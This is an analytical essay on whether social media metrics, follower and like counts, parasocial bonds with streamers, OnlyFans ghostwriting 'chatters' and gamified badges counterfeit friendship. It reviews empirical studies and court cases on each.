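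Hanson is right that we need evidence that people misjudge themselves, because temptation they foresee and plan around may do them very little harm. Another commenter asked him whether the number of people whose addictions make them deeply unhappy was good evidence that we misjudge ourselves. It is some evidence, but mostly about people with severe problems, who may differ from someone who spends more time on her phone than she meant to.

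Hanson also assumes in his examples that people can avoid the temptation without giving up much else. An office worker who changes jobs to escape a vending machine can still see her friends. Avoiding an endless feed is harder if her friends' messages are in the same app. Hanson could reply that if enough people wanted the messages without the feed, a company would make money by selling them that. Whether one would do so depends on how it gets paid and how easily her friends could switch with her.

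### The case against the business model

Those who blame incentives argue that a company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, whether or not they are glad afterwards that they stayed. Users don't pay, so they can't show dissatisfaction by refusing to, and they can't easily move to a rival because their friends would have to move too. Some also stay longer than they meant to. Such a company has a reason to offer something hollow however it designs its product, while a company with a different source of income could use the same A/B tests to make something good. Few people object when a hospital counts infections and tries to reduce them, though it is also optimizing a number.

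Advertising can affect what people say even when no program ranks it. Cocking and Matthews borrow an example from Noam Chomsky, who noticed that commentators on American television had to make their point between two commercials. A conventional opinion fits in that time because it needs no defense, but an unusual one needs evidence that the speaker has no time to give, so the speaker sounds like a crank. Television networks did count their viewers, but the short time between commercials was enough to put unusual opinions at a disadvantage.

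*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes in detail how incentives and measurement work together. Narayanan thinks platforms deliberately rely on quick, automatic reactions. Their engineers call this "frictionless design" and treat a user's second thoughts as an obstacle. In early 2021, Facebook used surveys of its users to train a program that classified posts as good or bad for the world. When the company moved the bad posts lower in people's feeds, objectionable content fell, but people also opened the app less often, so Facebook switched to a weaker version. The company had a better measure than engagement, at least by its users' own judgement, but gave up part of the benefit to keep them visiting.

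Even so, Narayanan doesn't think that profit is "the entire answer". A company can't work out how one post will affect a person's life a year later, but it can see within seconds whether she watched it. Researchers at YouTube explained in 2016 that they trained their program on what people watched, rather than on thumbs-up clicks, because they had vastly more data about watching. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of her reactions to more than half a million videos. A charity that ran a social network would be tempted to use such data for the same reason.

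He illustrates the difficulty with several reasons a user might leave. If the posts bore her, the program already works to prevent that. If she enjoys two hours of videos but feels bad afterwards and stays away the next day, an A/B test will detect it. But she might realize after six months that the app has done nothing for her. By then the company has made many changes, and unless it has run a very long test, it can't tell which drove her away. She might also leave because she thinks the app harms democracy. No A/B test can measure that harm, since it affects both groups.

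Friendship falls mostly under the six-month problem. Friendships take time to form, and people can lose touch so gradually that no single day looks different from the one before. The quickest and most plentiful data would therefore be of little use to a company that wanted to protect its users' friendships. This weakens the claim that measurement is not to blame. Counting does no harm in itself, but a company that relies on whatever it can count quickly will neglect goods that develop slowly.

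Long experiments can reveal effects that short ones miss. Narayanan reports that when Facebook sent people more notifications, they used it more at first, but over a year the effect reversed. This gives Hanson's view some support, since people did eventually protect themselves. It also shows that a company may lose money by trusting a short test, so better measurement is sometimes in its own interest.

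Narayanan's account fits less well with the complaint about weak competition. He describes Instagram and Facebook under heavy commercial pressure to copy TikTok, which chooses most of what people see by predicting what will hold their attention. Yudkowsky also thought that competition made products more addictive. Both complaints can be right if companies compete fiercely for people's time but users can't take their friends with them when they leave. In that case, more rivals would do little good unless people could also move their contacts between services.

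Narayanan objects to ranking by engagement, which he says leaves little room for people who just want to talk with a small group, but he doesn't want to abolish recommendation programs. He notes that by 2016 Instagram's users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds, so the posts had to be ranked somehow. Showing the newest first is also an algorithm, and it favours people who already have large audiences. He values TikTok for finding him videos about restaurants in Princeton, a town too small to support an account devoted to them.

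### Testing the incentive explanation

If advertising is to blame, products that don't make their money from attention should have less of the problem, and some do seem to. Narayanan says that video makers who depend on a feed often publish a lot of weaker material hoping that something will go viral, and that writers are drawn to the newsletter service Substack partly because their income there is more predictable. Netflix, which charged a subscription, ran a million-dollar competition in 2006 to predict how highly its customers would rate films. A rating comes closer to a viewer's own judgement than the number of minutes she watched. But Netflix later replaced this target with something more complex while still charging for subscriptions, so the way a company is paid doesn't determine what it measures.

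Console games are a harder case for this explanation. Players usually pay before they start, yet Egerton describes how Microsoft's Xbox 360 made collectable "achievements" standard from about 2005 and Sony's PlayStation 3 added "trophies" in 2008. Some are tied to finishing the game, and others are deliberately silly, such as jumping over a skipping rope 1,000 times in *Final Fantasy IX*. Nintendo also sells consoles and games, but has mostly done without them. These badges may also be harmless. Players were already inventing their own challenges, and in 2002 one published a guide to finishing *Final Fantasy VII* without using one of its main features. Egerton worries that when badges become an industry norm, players have less freedom to decide for themselves how to play.

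A customer who has already paid may also be worth more if she keeps playing. Egerton cites the game designer Adrian Hon, who thinks companies gamify games to make as much money as possible. Hon's example is "loot boxes", random rewards that draw players back. *World of Warcraft* charged a monthly fee, so its maker had a reason to keep people subscribed even without advertisers. The incentive explanation works better if it covers any arrangement, including advertising, in which the seller earns more when the customer stays longer. A game sold once, with nothing further to buy, should then be among the safest products.

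Even this version doesn't cover all of Nguyen's concerns. Nobody earned more money from his obsession with journal rankings, and his relative's friends had already bought their Fitbits when step counts came to dominate their holiday. Someone who blames incentives can call these a separate problem, but must then accept that scores can dominate people's decisions without a business model behind them.

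A fair test would also have to account for how people who pay for an app differ from those who don't. They may have more money, more self-control or a clearer idea of what they want. Researchers would need to assign people at random to a free or paid version, and the company would need to redesign the paid version to suit its subscribers. If the company only removed the advertisements and kept the same ranking program, most of the suspected cause would remain.

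### Where the three views disagree

The first disagreement is about whether any part of the good is missing. Critics say that a follower count involves no mutual goodwill and that a tile-matching game offers no challenge. Defenders say that two people exchanging messages have everything Aristotle required of friendship. Both can be right because they are describing different things, so the question has to be settled separately for each product. People who blame incentives can accept either answer.

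A product can lack part of a good, such as friendship, without replacing it. Cocking and Matthews have a low opinion of online friendship, but they say it may add to other friendships or replace them, depending on the person. They expect it to help people who are very shy or have difficulty speaking. To find out whether a product displaces friendship, researchers need to know what its users would otherwise have done. An hour of scrolling that replaces an hour of television does not displace friendship. If incentives are to blame, displacement should be greater where the seller earns more from each extra hour of use.

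The views also differ in how much weight they give users' own opinions. For Hanson, if a person understands her habits and keeps them, that mostly answers the critics. Contented users would count against Yudkowsky's account, but less against Nguyen's, because someone whose values have been captured may be pleased with her follower count. Those who blame incentives expect regret to be most common where companies sell users' attention.

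The defenders see little need for better measures. Nguyen doubts that any number simple enough for an institution to use widely can capture what matters. The incentive explanation implies that better measures are available and that companies would adopt them if they were paid to. Facebook's weakened program supports the incentive explanation, while the six-month problem is closer to Nguyen's view. Facebook's 2018 attempt to reward "meaningful social interactions" is a more direct test.

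The explanations also disagree about what will happen as optimizers become more capable. If the problem is that they pursue a crude number, greater capability should make it worse. If the problem is how the owner gets paid, a more capable program will serve that owner better, for good or ill. If the goods are real, people may get more of them. Existing products are a limited guide because their programs were poor at predicting individual behaviour. Narayanan reported in 2023 that people engaged with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with only a little over 5 per cent on TikTok.

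## Do follower and like counts change what people seek from each other?

Follower and like counts best fit Nguyen's argument that a score can take over a person's values. Social networks display them beside almost everything a person posts, and she can easily read them as a measure of how much others care about her.

### What the number records

A follower count is the number of accounts signed up to receive someone's posts. When a woman gains a follower, her count rises by one whether the follower is her sister or a stranger who saw a photo of her dog. The count doesn't show whether her followers know her, whether she knows them, whether they wish her well, or which of them would feel obliged to help if she fell ill. Friends usually owe each other something, but a follower can leave at any time without explanation.

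Follower and like counts became targets partly because people could earn money from them. PhoneArena's *Instagram tests hiding "Likes" in the U.S. as influencers get nervous* describes influencers, who promote products to an online audience, as having a job that depends on these numbers. Sellers responded by supplying followers and likes in bulk from fake accounts. Someone who buys followers knows that they aren't admirers, and may only want to mislead advertisers. That is a dishonest response to an ordinary incentive rather than value capture. But it makes the count a worse guide to popularity for everyone else, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

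In an interview he reproduces in *Demetricators Featured in The Telegraph*, the artist Ben Grosser argued that people want bigger numbers even without such rewards. "Ten likes is good, but I'd really prefer 11," he said. Many people will recognize the feeling, but it isn't evidence that likes change what anyone does.

### Whether likes make people post sooner

A rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that delivers food, presses the lever faster when food arrives at a higher average rate, because it misses more food when it pauses. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect how people post on social media in the same way.

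In their model, a user decides how long to wait before posting again. Waiting a time τ has two costs. Posting takes effort, and posting in quick succession takes more, so the effort cost is C/τ, where C depends on the user. Waiting also means missing likes, at a cost of R̄ × τ, where R̄ is her running estimate of her average reward. After a post that earns R likes, she compares the result with these costs:

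δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ

If R doesn't depend on how long the user waits, the total of the two costs is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄). With C = 4 and R̄ = 1, the best gap is two days. If R̄ rises to 4, the best gap falls to one day. The user in the model finds this gap by trial and error. If she waits longer than last time and δ is negative, she shortens the next gap. She also raises her estimate of R̄ whenever δ is positive, which makes her post sooner too.

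Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to 851,946 Instagram posts by 2,039 people, all of whom had entered a photography contest in 2014. For about 70 per cent of the users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. When a user's estimated average reward was high, the gap between posts was about 18 per cent shorter than when it was low, or roughly eight hours. Because some Instagram users have money at stake or buy fake likes, the team repeated the analysis on 2,127 members of forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. There, the gaps were 8, 16 and 18 per cent shorter, respectively, when reward was high.

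These figures don't prove that likes caused the faster posting. Someone on holiday may take better photographs and post more of them, so likes and posts rise together. To address this, Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each person received 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. They waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

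Likes can therefore affect how soon people post, but that doesn't show that likes change what people value. People also talk more at dinner when their friends laugh at their jokes, and we don't take that as a sign that their values have changed. The model treats a like from a close friend and one from a stranger as the same, and Lindström and colleagues leave reciprocity between users for later research. The model also predicts when people post but not what they post, so we can't use it to distinguish a woman who enjoys her friends' replies from one who has begun to post for the number of likes.

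In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users, analysing one group first and then checking their results on a second. Likes again predicted how soon people posted. But Lindström's model fitted the data less well than one that combined learning from likes with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the response. The most frequent posters relied more on habit, so they didn't necessarily pursue likes more keenly than others did. Turner and colleagues found no link between these patterns and users' happiness, but say their study may have been too small to detect one.

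Teenagers may care more about likes than adults do. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted Lindström's model to data from 16,613 Instagram users. They estimated that teenagers' learning rate, or how strongly they adjusted to likes, was 44 per cent higher than that of adults in their thirties. This age difference was small (0.08 standard deviations) compared with the variation among people of the same age. In a separate experiment, 194 people received around 30 likes per post in the first half and between 6 and 18 in the second. Teenagers' mood fell by about six points on a 100-point scale, and adults' by about three. Every participant had the half with more likes first, so boredom may explain some of the fall.

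### Whether likes change what people say

For value capture, the content of posts matters more than their timing. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained a program to recognize moral outrage in tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about the confirmation of the US judge Brett Kavanaugh, and half about a passenger whom staff dragged off a United Airlines flight.

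Brady and colleagues found that people expressed slightly more outrage on the day after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual. If someone usually got five likes and shares per tweet and then got ten for an outraged one, her outrage would be expected to rise by 2 to 3 per cent the next day. That is about a quarter of a tweet more for a person who averaged ten outraged tweets a day. Brady and colleagues point out that such changes could accumulate, and that politicians and others with large audiences may get far bigger jumps in likes. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already done most of their learning.

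Two experiments with 120 people each tested cause and effect. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed and then chose 30 times which of two political tweets to post. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. People who had seen a mostly outraged feed chose outrage from the start, by odds of about five to one. Those who had seen only neutral tweets tended to begin with neutral ones, but shifted towards outrage as the likes came in. People therefore learned both from the likes they received and from what others posted.

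However, Brady and colleagues had told these participants to collect as many likes as possible and rewarded them for it. The experiments therefore show that people can work out what earns likes when likes are the goal, but not that people adopt that goal by themselves, which Nguyen's theory depends on. The Twitter data come closer because nobody told those users what to aim for, but a user may also repeat a successful complaint because she wants more people to hear it. Brady and colleagues also measured what people wrote, not how angry they felt.

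Some evidence suggests the same pattern outside politics. *The Language of Approval* (2025) cites research on Reddit, a discussion site where readers vote on posts, in which people whose posts received many votes or awards later wrote posts that were even better received. In *Beyond Likes* (2025), feedback from peers pushed people towards content that was already popular, while feedback from experts moved them towards content that met a standard of quality. The effect of peer feedback resembles Nguyen's example of the artists who all try to please one another, though choosing popular posts in a study is very different from changing one's taste.

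If likes do encourage outrage, they may make people harder to know. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* that readers tend to see more outrage in a post than its author felt, especially if they rely on social media to learn about politics. A follower who reads someone's posts every day could therefore judge her temper less accurately than a colleague who has lunch with her.

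### Taking the number away

If counts change what people want from each other, hiding them should change something too. Grosser tried this in 2012 with Facebook Demetricator, a free browser extension that removed the numbers from Facebook. A post liked by 20,000 people carried only the words "people like this", and a profile listed "Friends" without a number (The Society Pages, 2012). He made a version for Twitter in 2018 and later one for Instagram, according to the University of Illinois, where he teaches. In *Abstract for Theorizing the Web 2014*, Grosser argues that Facebook's numbers compel users to "reimagine both self and friendship in quantitative terms".

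Demetricator was an artwork rather than an experiment. The people who installed it had chosen to hide the numbers, so we can't infer from their reactions how everyone else would respond. It also hid the counts only on their own screens, so their friends still saw them.

In April 2019 Instagram announced a much larger test of the idea, a trial that hid the total number of likes on a photograph from everyone except the person who posted it. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said he wanted to make it "less of a competition" and give people more space to connect with those they love. The Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) reports, based on internal documents, that the company also hoped to improve its reputation.

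Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts* (May 2021) reports Mosseri as saying that hiding likes had much less effect than the company expected on how people felt and how much they used the app. Some users liked the change and others hated it. Instagram kept the counts visible by default and let people turn them off. Facebook employees had told Mark Zuckerberg something similar in 2020. Their slide, which Screenagers quotes from a Wall Street Journal report, read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Teenagers in the company's focus groups had nevertheless said that like counts made them anxious.

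Hiding the totals did seem to affect how often people liked posts. PhoneArena reports that influencers with 5,000 to 20,000 followers lost between 3 and 15 per cent of their likes in most of the test countries, and that larger influencers in Brazil lost 28 per cent. In Japan, some groups gained about 6 per cent. One explanation for the losses is that people are more willing to like a post that others have already liked. If so, a post's high count is partly the result of people seeing its earlier count.

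Grosser thinks the company designed its test to find nothing. He objects in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that users couldn't truly hide their own like counts, that the setting was hard to switch on and off, and that Instagram left all its other numbers in place. Someone who can't see the likes on a post can count its comments instead. His suspicion about Instagram's motive is hard to check, but he is right that the test hid only some of the numbers.

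*The Uneven Benefits of Hiding Social Cues* describes a more thorough version of this experiment, run by independent researchers with far fewer people. For three weeks, 140 people, mostly in their early twenties, used Instagram through a special app that hid the numbers from 64 of them, chosen at random. Those 64 viewed fewer photographs than the others (49 on average, against 88) but used the app on about as many days. At the end they were no happier, and they had disclosed no more about themselves. Some philosophers think mutual disclosure is what makes friends intimate.

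They did report slightly more support from other people. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it was no longer significant when the researchers corrected for the groups' different follower counts. The researchers also tested six outcomes. If hiding the numbers had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

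In June 2024, X, formerly Twitter, kept like counts visible but hid who had liked a post from everyone except the post's author. In *When "Likers" Go Private*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) expected people to become freer with likes for politicians, sex workers and other accounts that they might not want to endorse in public. They compared 154,122 posts from before and after the change and could detect no increase. Yet the 203 users they surveyed said they would be somewhat more willing to like such posts in private. Researchers should therefore be careful about relying on how people say they would respond to a design change.

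### What the weak results mean for value capture

Value capture implies that people will post differently once they can't see their own score. Instagram's trial was a poor test of this because users could still see the likes on their own posts. The trial is evidence against the narrower claim that people feel pressure mainly because others can see their score.

The published results also concern how people felt and how long they stayed, whereas Nguyen's theory is about what they aim for. Someone might spend as long on Instagram as before and feel no happier, but post a blurred picture of her grandmother's birthday instead of a flattering one of herself. Researchers would need to look at the pictures to detect that change.

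Nguyen's defenders can't explain every weak result by saying that users switched to counting comments, however. If that were the reason, we would expect a bigger change when a site hides comments as well. The three-week experiment hid more of the numbers and still found no change in disclosure. It was too small and too short to rule out a modest effect, particularly if people need months to lose interest in their score, but it doesn't support the idea that ordinary users are deeply attached to the numbers.

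Some users may never have treated the numbers as a score. In a Twitter announcement quoted by Fortune (2021), Mosseri said that some people still wanted to see like counts, particularly to track what was popular. These people resemble the campaigner whom Nguyen calls value-independent, because they treat the number as information. Capture may then affect only a minority, such as teenagers who worry about their standing or people who hope to become influencers. An average across millions of users could easily hide a large effect on a few.

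### Whether counts take the place of friends

None of these studies tracked people's friendships to see whether chasing likes weakened them. Lindström and colleagues mention earlier work that compares heavy use to an addiction that crowds out direct contact with people, but they say their data can't show whether intense use is harmful. The data include times and likes, but not whether users spent time with people in person.

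Even if researchers found that people who seek followers have fewer close friends, they would still have to work out whether one caused the other. A teenager who moves to a new town may start posting for strangers because she is lonely, and stop once she makes friends. Another may have plenty of friends but gradually stop calling them because strangers respond faster. A third may find close relationships difficult and so prefer an audience, in which case neither habit causes the other. A single survey would find many followers and few friends in all three cases. Researchers could tell them apart by asking the same people about their friendships several times over a few years, and by hiding the counts from some of them at random.

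Experiments on quitting a platform don't isolate the effect of follower and like counts either. According to court filings reported by The Jakarta Post (2025), Meta's researchers found that people felt less lonely after a week off Facebook, but those people had given up the feed and the arguments as well as the counts.

Of the three conditions for a counterfeit, the evidence is clearest that follower and like counts lack part of what makes friendship good, because a large following doesn't involve mutual recognition. This is less true of likes exchanged between friends. The counts also attract people, though the measured effects are modest and some of the attraction may be the ordinary pleasure of getting a response. It has not been shown that they take friendship's place. For a woman with fifty thousand followers who still sees her friends every week, the count is not a counterfeit. It would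 become one if she stopped seeing them because her followers seemed to be enough, and nobody yet knows how often that happens.

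## Is following a streamer a kind of friendship?

A follower count includes people who signed up once and never came back. A live streamer's regulars may spend several evenings a week watching her, and some come to feel that they know her. People felt similarly about broadcasters long before follow buttons existed.

### The friendly voice on the radio

The term "parasocial relationship" comes from a 1956 essay by Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl about radio, television and film performers who seemed to be on friendly terms with their whole audience. In passages that Reagle quotes in *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*, they wrote that hosts take "the greatest pains" to create an illusion of intimacy, but that "reciprocity between the two can only be suggested". A host might look into the camera, ask how everyone's week has been and pause as if for an answer. Horton and Wohl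 called this a "simulacrum of conversational give and take", a phrase Hippel (2003) quotes in *Parasoziale Interaktion*. The host controls the whole exchange, and a viewer who dislikes it can only switch off.

Horton and Wohl thought such bonds complemented most people's social lives and replaced ordinary company only for a few, according to the encyclopedia article *Parasocial interaction*. This was an informed guess about audiences they hadn't measured, since they based the essay on observing broadcasters rather than on experiments, according to AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*. If these bonds are hollow, A/B testing didn't make them so, because the performers had little more than ratings and letters to guide them.

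### What a live chat adds

On Twitch, the largest live-streaming site, people broadcast themselves playing video games or just talking, and viewers type messages in a chat beside the video. The University of Florida's *More is Not Necessarily Merrier* calls Twitch a "masspersonal" medium because it combines broadcasting with personal conversation. The streamer can read the chat and sometimes answers it, so the exchange can be reciprocal rather than only seem so.

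A viewer can also learn a lot about a streamer. Someone who watches her lose at a difficult game for four hours sees many of the unintended signals that Cocking and Matthews found missing from email. But the streamer sees only the viewer's username and whatever he chooses to type.

A streamer's attention is scarce, and she can sell it. Suppose that 3,000 people are watching, 300 of them each write a message every minute, and she can answer six. A free message then has a one in 50 chance of a reply. A viewer who wants to be sure of being noticed can pay to have his message appear on the screen, often with a computer voice reading it aloud, and she will usually thank him by name. He can also subscribe for a monthly fee, which sets off an alert on the stream and puts a badge beside his name in the chat. The badge changes the longer he subscribes, and he loses it if he stops paying. Many streamers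 also display a list of top donors or a bar showing progress towards a target, so everyone watching can see that other people are giving and that the streamer notices when they do.

If a streamer's audience grows tenfold and viewers write at the same rate, the chance of a free reply falls to one in 500. Being noticed becomes harder and more impressive, so she can charge more for it. Even if she is fond of her regulars and dislikes this part of the job, she earns more when viewers want her attention and can't easily get it for free.

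Kowert and Daniel (2021), in *The one-and-a-half sided parasocial relationship*, argue that live streaming has moved these bonds away from the classic one-sided kind. According to the psychology magazine Spiegeloog, they mean that viewers might get an answer, feel strongly attached to the community around the stream, and are more emotionally involved and immersed than a television audience. "One and a half" describes the average viewer of a large stream fairly well, but viewers' relationships with streamers vary widely. A streamer with 20 regulars may know about their jobs and children, and some of those relationships could be friendships by Aristotle's standard.

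The replies do seem to affect how viewers feel. IC4ML, a media literacy organization, describes an experiment by Wulf and colleagues (2021) in which people used a simulated version of Twitch and recorded their reactions when, for example, their subscription appeared on the screen or the streamer answered the chat. Any interaction with the streamer strengthened their sense of a bond. A few seconds of acknowledgement can therefore make the relationship feel closer, even though the streamer learns almost nothing about the viewer. In a 2020 survey by the research firm GlobalWebIndex, about half of live-stream viewers rated interaction on streams as roughly as real and valuable as interaction offline, though some may have been thinking of the other people in the chat.

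### How fans rate the bond

*People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies, with a total of 3,085 people, that compared parasocial relationships with ordinary ones. The studies asked about YouTube creators, celebrities and fictional characters rather than live streamers.

In the first study, ten YouTube creators promoted a survey to their viewers, and 1,688 people took part, with an average age of 22. Each participant named someone they were close to, an acquaintance, a creator they felt they knew well and a creator they didn't. They rated, from 1 to 7, how well each one met seven emotional needs, such as cheering them up when they were sad. The person they were close to scored highest, followed by the more familiar creator, the acquaintance and the less familiar creator. The order was the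 same in the second study, of 501 people in Britain and the United States recruited through a research website instead of through creators. Of the 1,087 people screened for that study, 52 per cent said they had at least one strong parasocial bond.

The instructions probably helped produce this order. Lotun and colleagues asked participants for a favourite creator they "may want to confide in" and an acquaintance they would be unlikely to confide in, so they were comparing a person's strongest parasocial bond with a deliberately weak ordinary one. The result doesn't mean that a YouTuber does more for people than a colleague they like and have lunch with.

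Participants also rated how responsive each person was, for example whether the person sees "the 'real' me". The favourite creator and the acquaintance scored about the same. Most creators don't know a given viewer exists, so a viewer who fully understood this would disagree that the creator sees the real them. Either some fans overestimate how well the creator sees them, or people also don't expect much from acquaintances.

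The second study found no differences between bonds with YouTubers and bonds with celebrities or fictional characters, even though a YouTuber, unlike a fictional character, might reply to a comment. Live streamers reply far more often, so the finding may not apply to them.

In the third study, Lotun and colleagues tested whether people turn to these bonds when someone has hurt them. They randomly assigned 896 people to write about a time when someone close had let them down or a time when that person had supported them. Participants then rated their favourite creator. Overall, the two groups gave similar ratings. Among people with high self-esteem, those who had written about being hurt rated the creator as more responsive but felt no closer to them. Lotun and colleagues had not predicted the direction of this effect and warn that it was small.

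Lotun and colleagues conclude that the gap between what fans feel and what a creator can actually do "matters less than one might expect", because feeling supported does people good. A hedonist would agree, provided the feeling lasts. But they also describe what a creator can't offer. A friend who usually sympathizes with someone's complaints may notice that sympathy is making that person feel worse today, and try to make her laugh instead. Someone relying on a video could feel even worse, because nobody is there to notice. Lotun and colleagues count it as an advantage that a creator can't reject or betray a fan. The bond is safer because the creator makes no decisions about the fan at all, which also means the creator never decides to help her.

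### Whether the bond replaces friends

All three studies measured how helpful people thought these bonds were. Lotun and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers would make people feel excluded, give them time with a close friend, an acquaintance, a favourite creator or nobody, and then measure how they felt.

Stein and colleagues argue in *Feeling better…but also less lonely?* that a television show can help someone through a lonely evening without making her a less lonely person. This is one way streams could take the place of friends. A man who calls his brother when he feels lonely may stop calling, without ever deciding to, if a stream relieves that loneliness every night. But the stream may also put him in a better mood to call.

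The evidence that lonely people use parasocial bonds to make up for missing company is mixed. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* (2026) found a link between loneliness and these bonds, partly through low life satisfaction, which fits the idea. It also cites research from the COVID-19 pandemic, when isolated people used social media to replace lost company and formed stronger bonds with the people they followed. But AURA Lab notes that studies have not consistently found that these bonds compensate for loneliness.

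People couldn't see their friends during the pandemic, so the findings from that period don't suggest that streamers replaced friends. It would be more useful to know what the same people did once they could meet again. If those with the strongest bonds to streamers went back to their friends as quickly as everyone else, the bonds were a temporary substitute. A slower return would be evidence of displacement, provided they had been no lonelier than the others to begin with.

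Fans can also become friends with each other. If two people talk in the same chat every night and ask what happened when the other misses one, they are becoming friends through a shared activity, as two football supporters might by watching matches together. Lotun and colleagues cite research linking fan communities to well-being independently of the bond with the star, and suggest that some of the benefit people credit to the star may come from other fans. *Harvesting easter eggs* cites a study by Liu in which people with stronger bonds to virtual idols (computer-generated performers) took a larger part in fan communities. We'd expect the opposite if the bond made people withdraw, although sociable people may simply do more of both.

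These communities have their own rankings. Reagle discusses a small study of devoted K-pop fans on Twitter, for which Malik and Haidar (2020) interviewed ten fans. Newcomers learned the group's habits, contributed and gradually gained followers, but very few ever ran a big account.

Defenders add that most fans know the star isn't their friend. This is probably true of someone watching a film actor, and Lotun's participants ranked the people close to them well above any creator. It is less clear for a viewer whom a streamer greets by name three times a week.

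### Writing to someone who isn't there

On OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for pornography, many fans are mistaken even about who is writing to them. The site offers what it calls "authentic relationships" with its creators, the people who post there, and subscribers can send them private messages. Management agencies hire "chatters" to write many of the replies in the creator's name.

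One person can't keep up with a large audience's messages. If a thousand subscribers each send one message a day and each reply takes a minute, answering them all takes almost 17 hours a day. WIRED's *Your Online Girlfriend Is a Workforce* (2024) reports that the site had 190 million users and about 2.1 million creators, and that even a modestly popular creator can't cope alone. Creators lose money when they leave messages unanswered. The founder of one agency told VICE that creators can make 50 to 60 per cent of their earnings through messaging, from tips and fees to chat or unlock pictures.

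Peachey (2024), in *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans*, obtained a 77-page manual that taught ghostwriters, known as chatters, how to win fans' trust. She found that agencies hired chatters in different time zones to keep accounts staffed around the clock, and that some earned as little as a dollar an hour. In *‘Icky and heartbreaking’*, a woman in the Philippines told the BBC's Vallance that she earned less than two dollars an hour pretending to be much better-paid models.

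Some agencies have replaced the chatters with software. Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2024) describes FlirtFlow, a chatbot that about half of one agency's 70 creators used, although OnlyFans forbids chatbots. The agency's chief executive, Luc Jaris, said it begins with small talk about a subscriber's home town, his boss and his dog. If you can't connect with him first, Jaris asked, "How are you supposed to get money out of him?" Friends ask about each other's dogs too, but here the answer goes into a sales record. These subscribers also believe they are talking to a woman they have seen, whereas people who use AI companions know they are talking to a program.

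Jaris was promoting his product and may have exaggerated how well it works. Subscribers have also found it hard to prove in court that a chatter deceived them. Court Watch's *OnlyFans sued after two guys realized they might not actually be talking* reports on two men who sued in 2025 but offered no proof that chatters had written to them. In N.Z. v. Fenix, subscribers alleged that agencies gave chatters scripts for getting the most money from each fan. *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* explains that a federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 but let the subscribers file a new version. The court ruled for OnlyFans again in May 2026, according to *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026). It rejected the fraud claim partly because the company had disclosed that third parties might be involved. But it let the subscribers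 pursue a privacy claim that the agencies had shown chatters the subscribers' identities and video requests. The court has not decided whether any of these allegations are true.

Lara, a creator who spoke to MEL Magazine, said that fans sometimes contacted her elsewhere to continue conversations she knew nothing about. She thought the chatters running her account had formed intimate relationships with these fans, and she felt sorry for the fans "because it wasn't me they were talking to". Even a kind chatter doesn't solve this problem, because the subscriber feels goodwill toward Lara, who hasn't read his messages. The chatter may feel some toward him, but he doesn't know that she exists, and someone else may be working her shift tomorrow.

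### Where the definition of a counterfeit fits

Popular streamers and hired chatters both attract people in some of the ways that friends do. Neither offers mutual goodwill that both people recognize, though a streamer with a small audience may offer it to some of her regulars. The main uncertainty is how often these relationships displace friendships, because the available studies only compare how people rate the two.

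Chatters come closest to meeting the definition. A subscriber who believes a woman reads his messages every night has much more reason to stop looking for a relationship than a viewer who knows he is one of 20,000. Some subscribers surely suspect the truth and treat the messages as a fantasy they enjoy paying for. For others, the messages may not have replaced anything, because they had no one else to write to.

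The chatters are also relevant to the dispute about causes. Advertising can't be to blame for them, because subscribers pay directly and no advertiser is involved. The broader complaint, about sellers who earn more when customers stay, still applies. Agencies try to raise revenue, and they can see which messages bring it in. Radio hosts in the 1950s had no such record for each listener, and they did the talking themselves.

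Streamers' viewers and OnlyFans subscribers also react differently to learning the truth. A viewer who hears that a famous streamer doesn't know him has usually learned nothing new, and will probably watch again tomorrow. The two men who sued OnlyFans in 2025 said they would have paid less or never subscribed if they had known they weren't talking to the creators. Their claim is easy to believe, even though they were suing for money and had a reason to make it.

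## Do points and badges crowd out the activity they reward?

Twitch subscribers get a badge that changes as they keep paying. Language apps, fitness trackers and websites for programmers also award badges, but often for things people already want to do, such as learning Spanish or going for a walk. Some psychologists think rewards like these can weaken a person's interest in the activity itself. If they are right, adding points to a hobby could make it less like play.

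### How the rewards work

Points give a user immediate feedback when she does something right. A badge sets a target and shows other people when she has reached it, and a leaderboard ranks her against them. A streak relies more on the fear of loss. If someone learning Spanish misses one day after 100 in a row, her counter goes back to zero, although she has forgotten almost nothing. The longer her streak, the more she has to lose, even if she learns no more from the 101st lesson than she did from the 11th.

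Many researchers explain these effects with self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent, free to make their own choices, and connected to others. *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related theory, which predicts that a reward should increase someone's interest if she takes it as a sign that she is doing well, and reduce it if she feels that it is controlling her.

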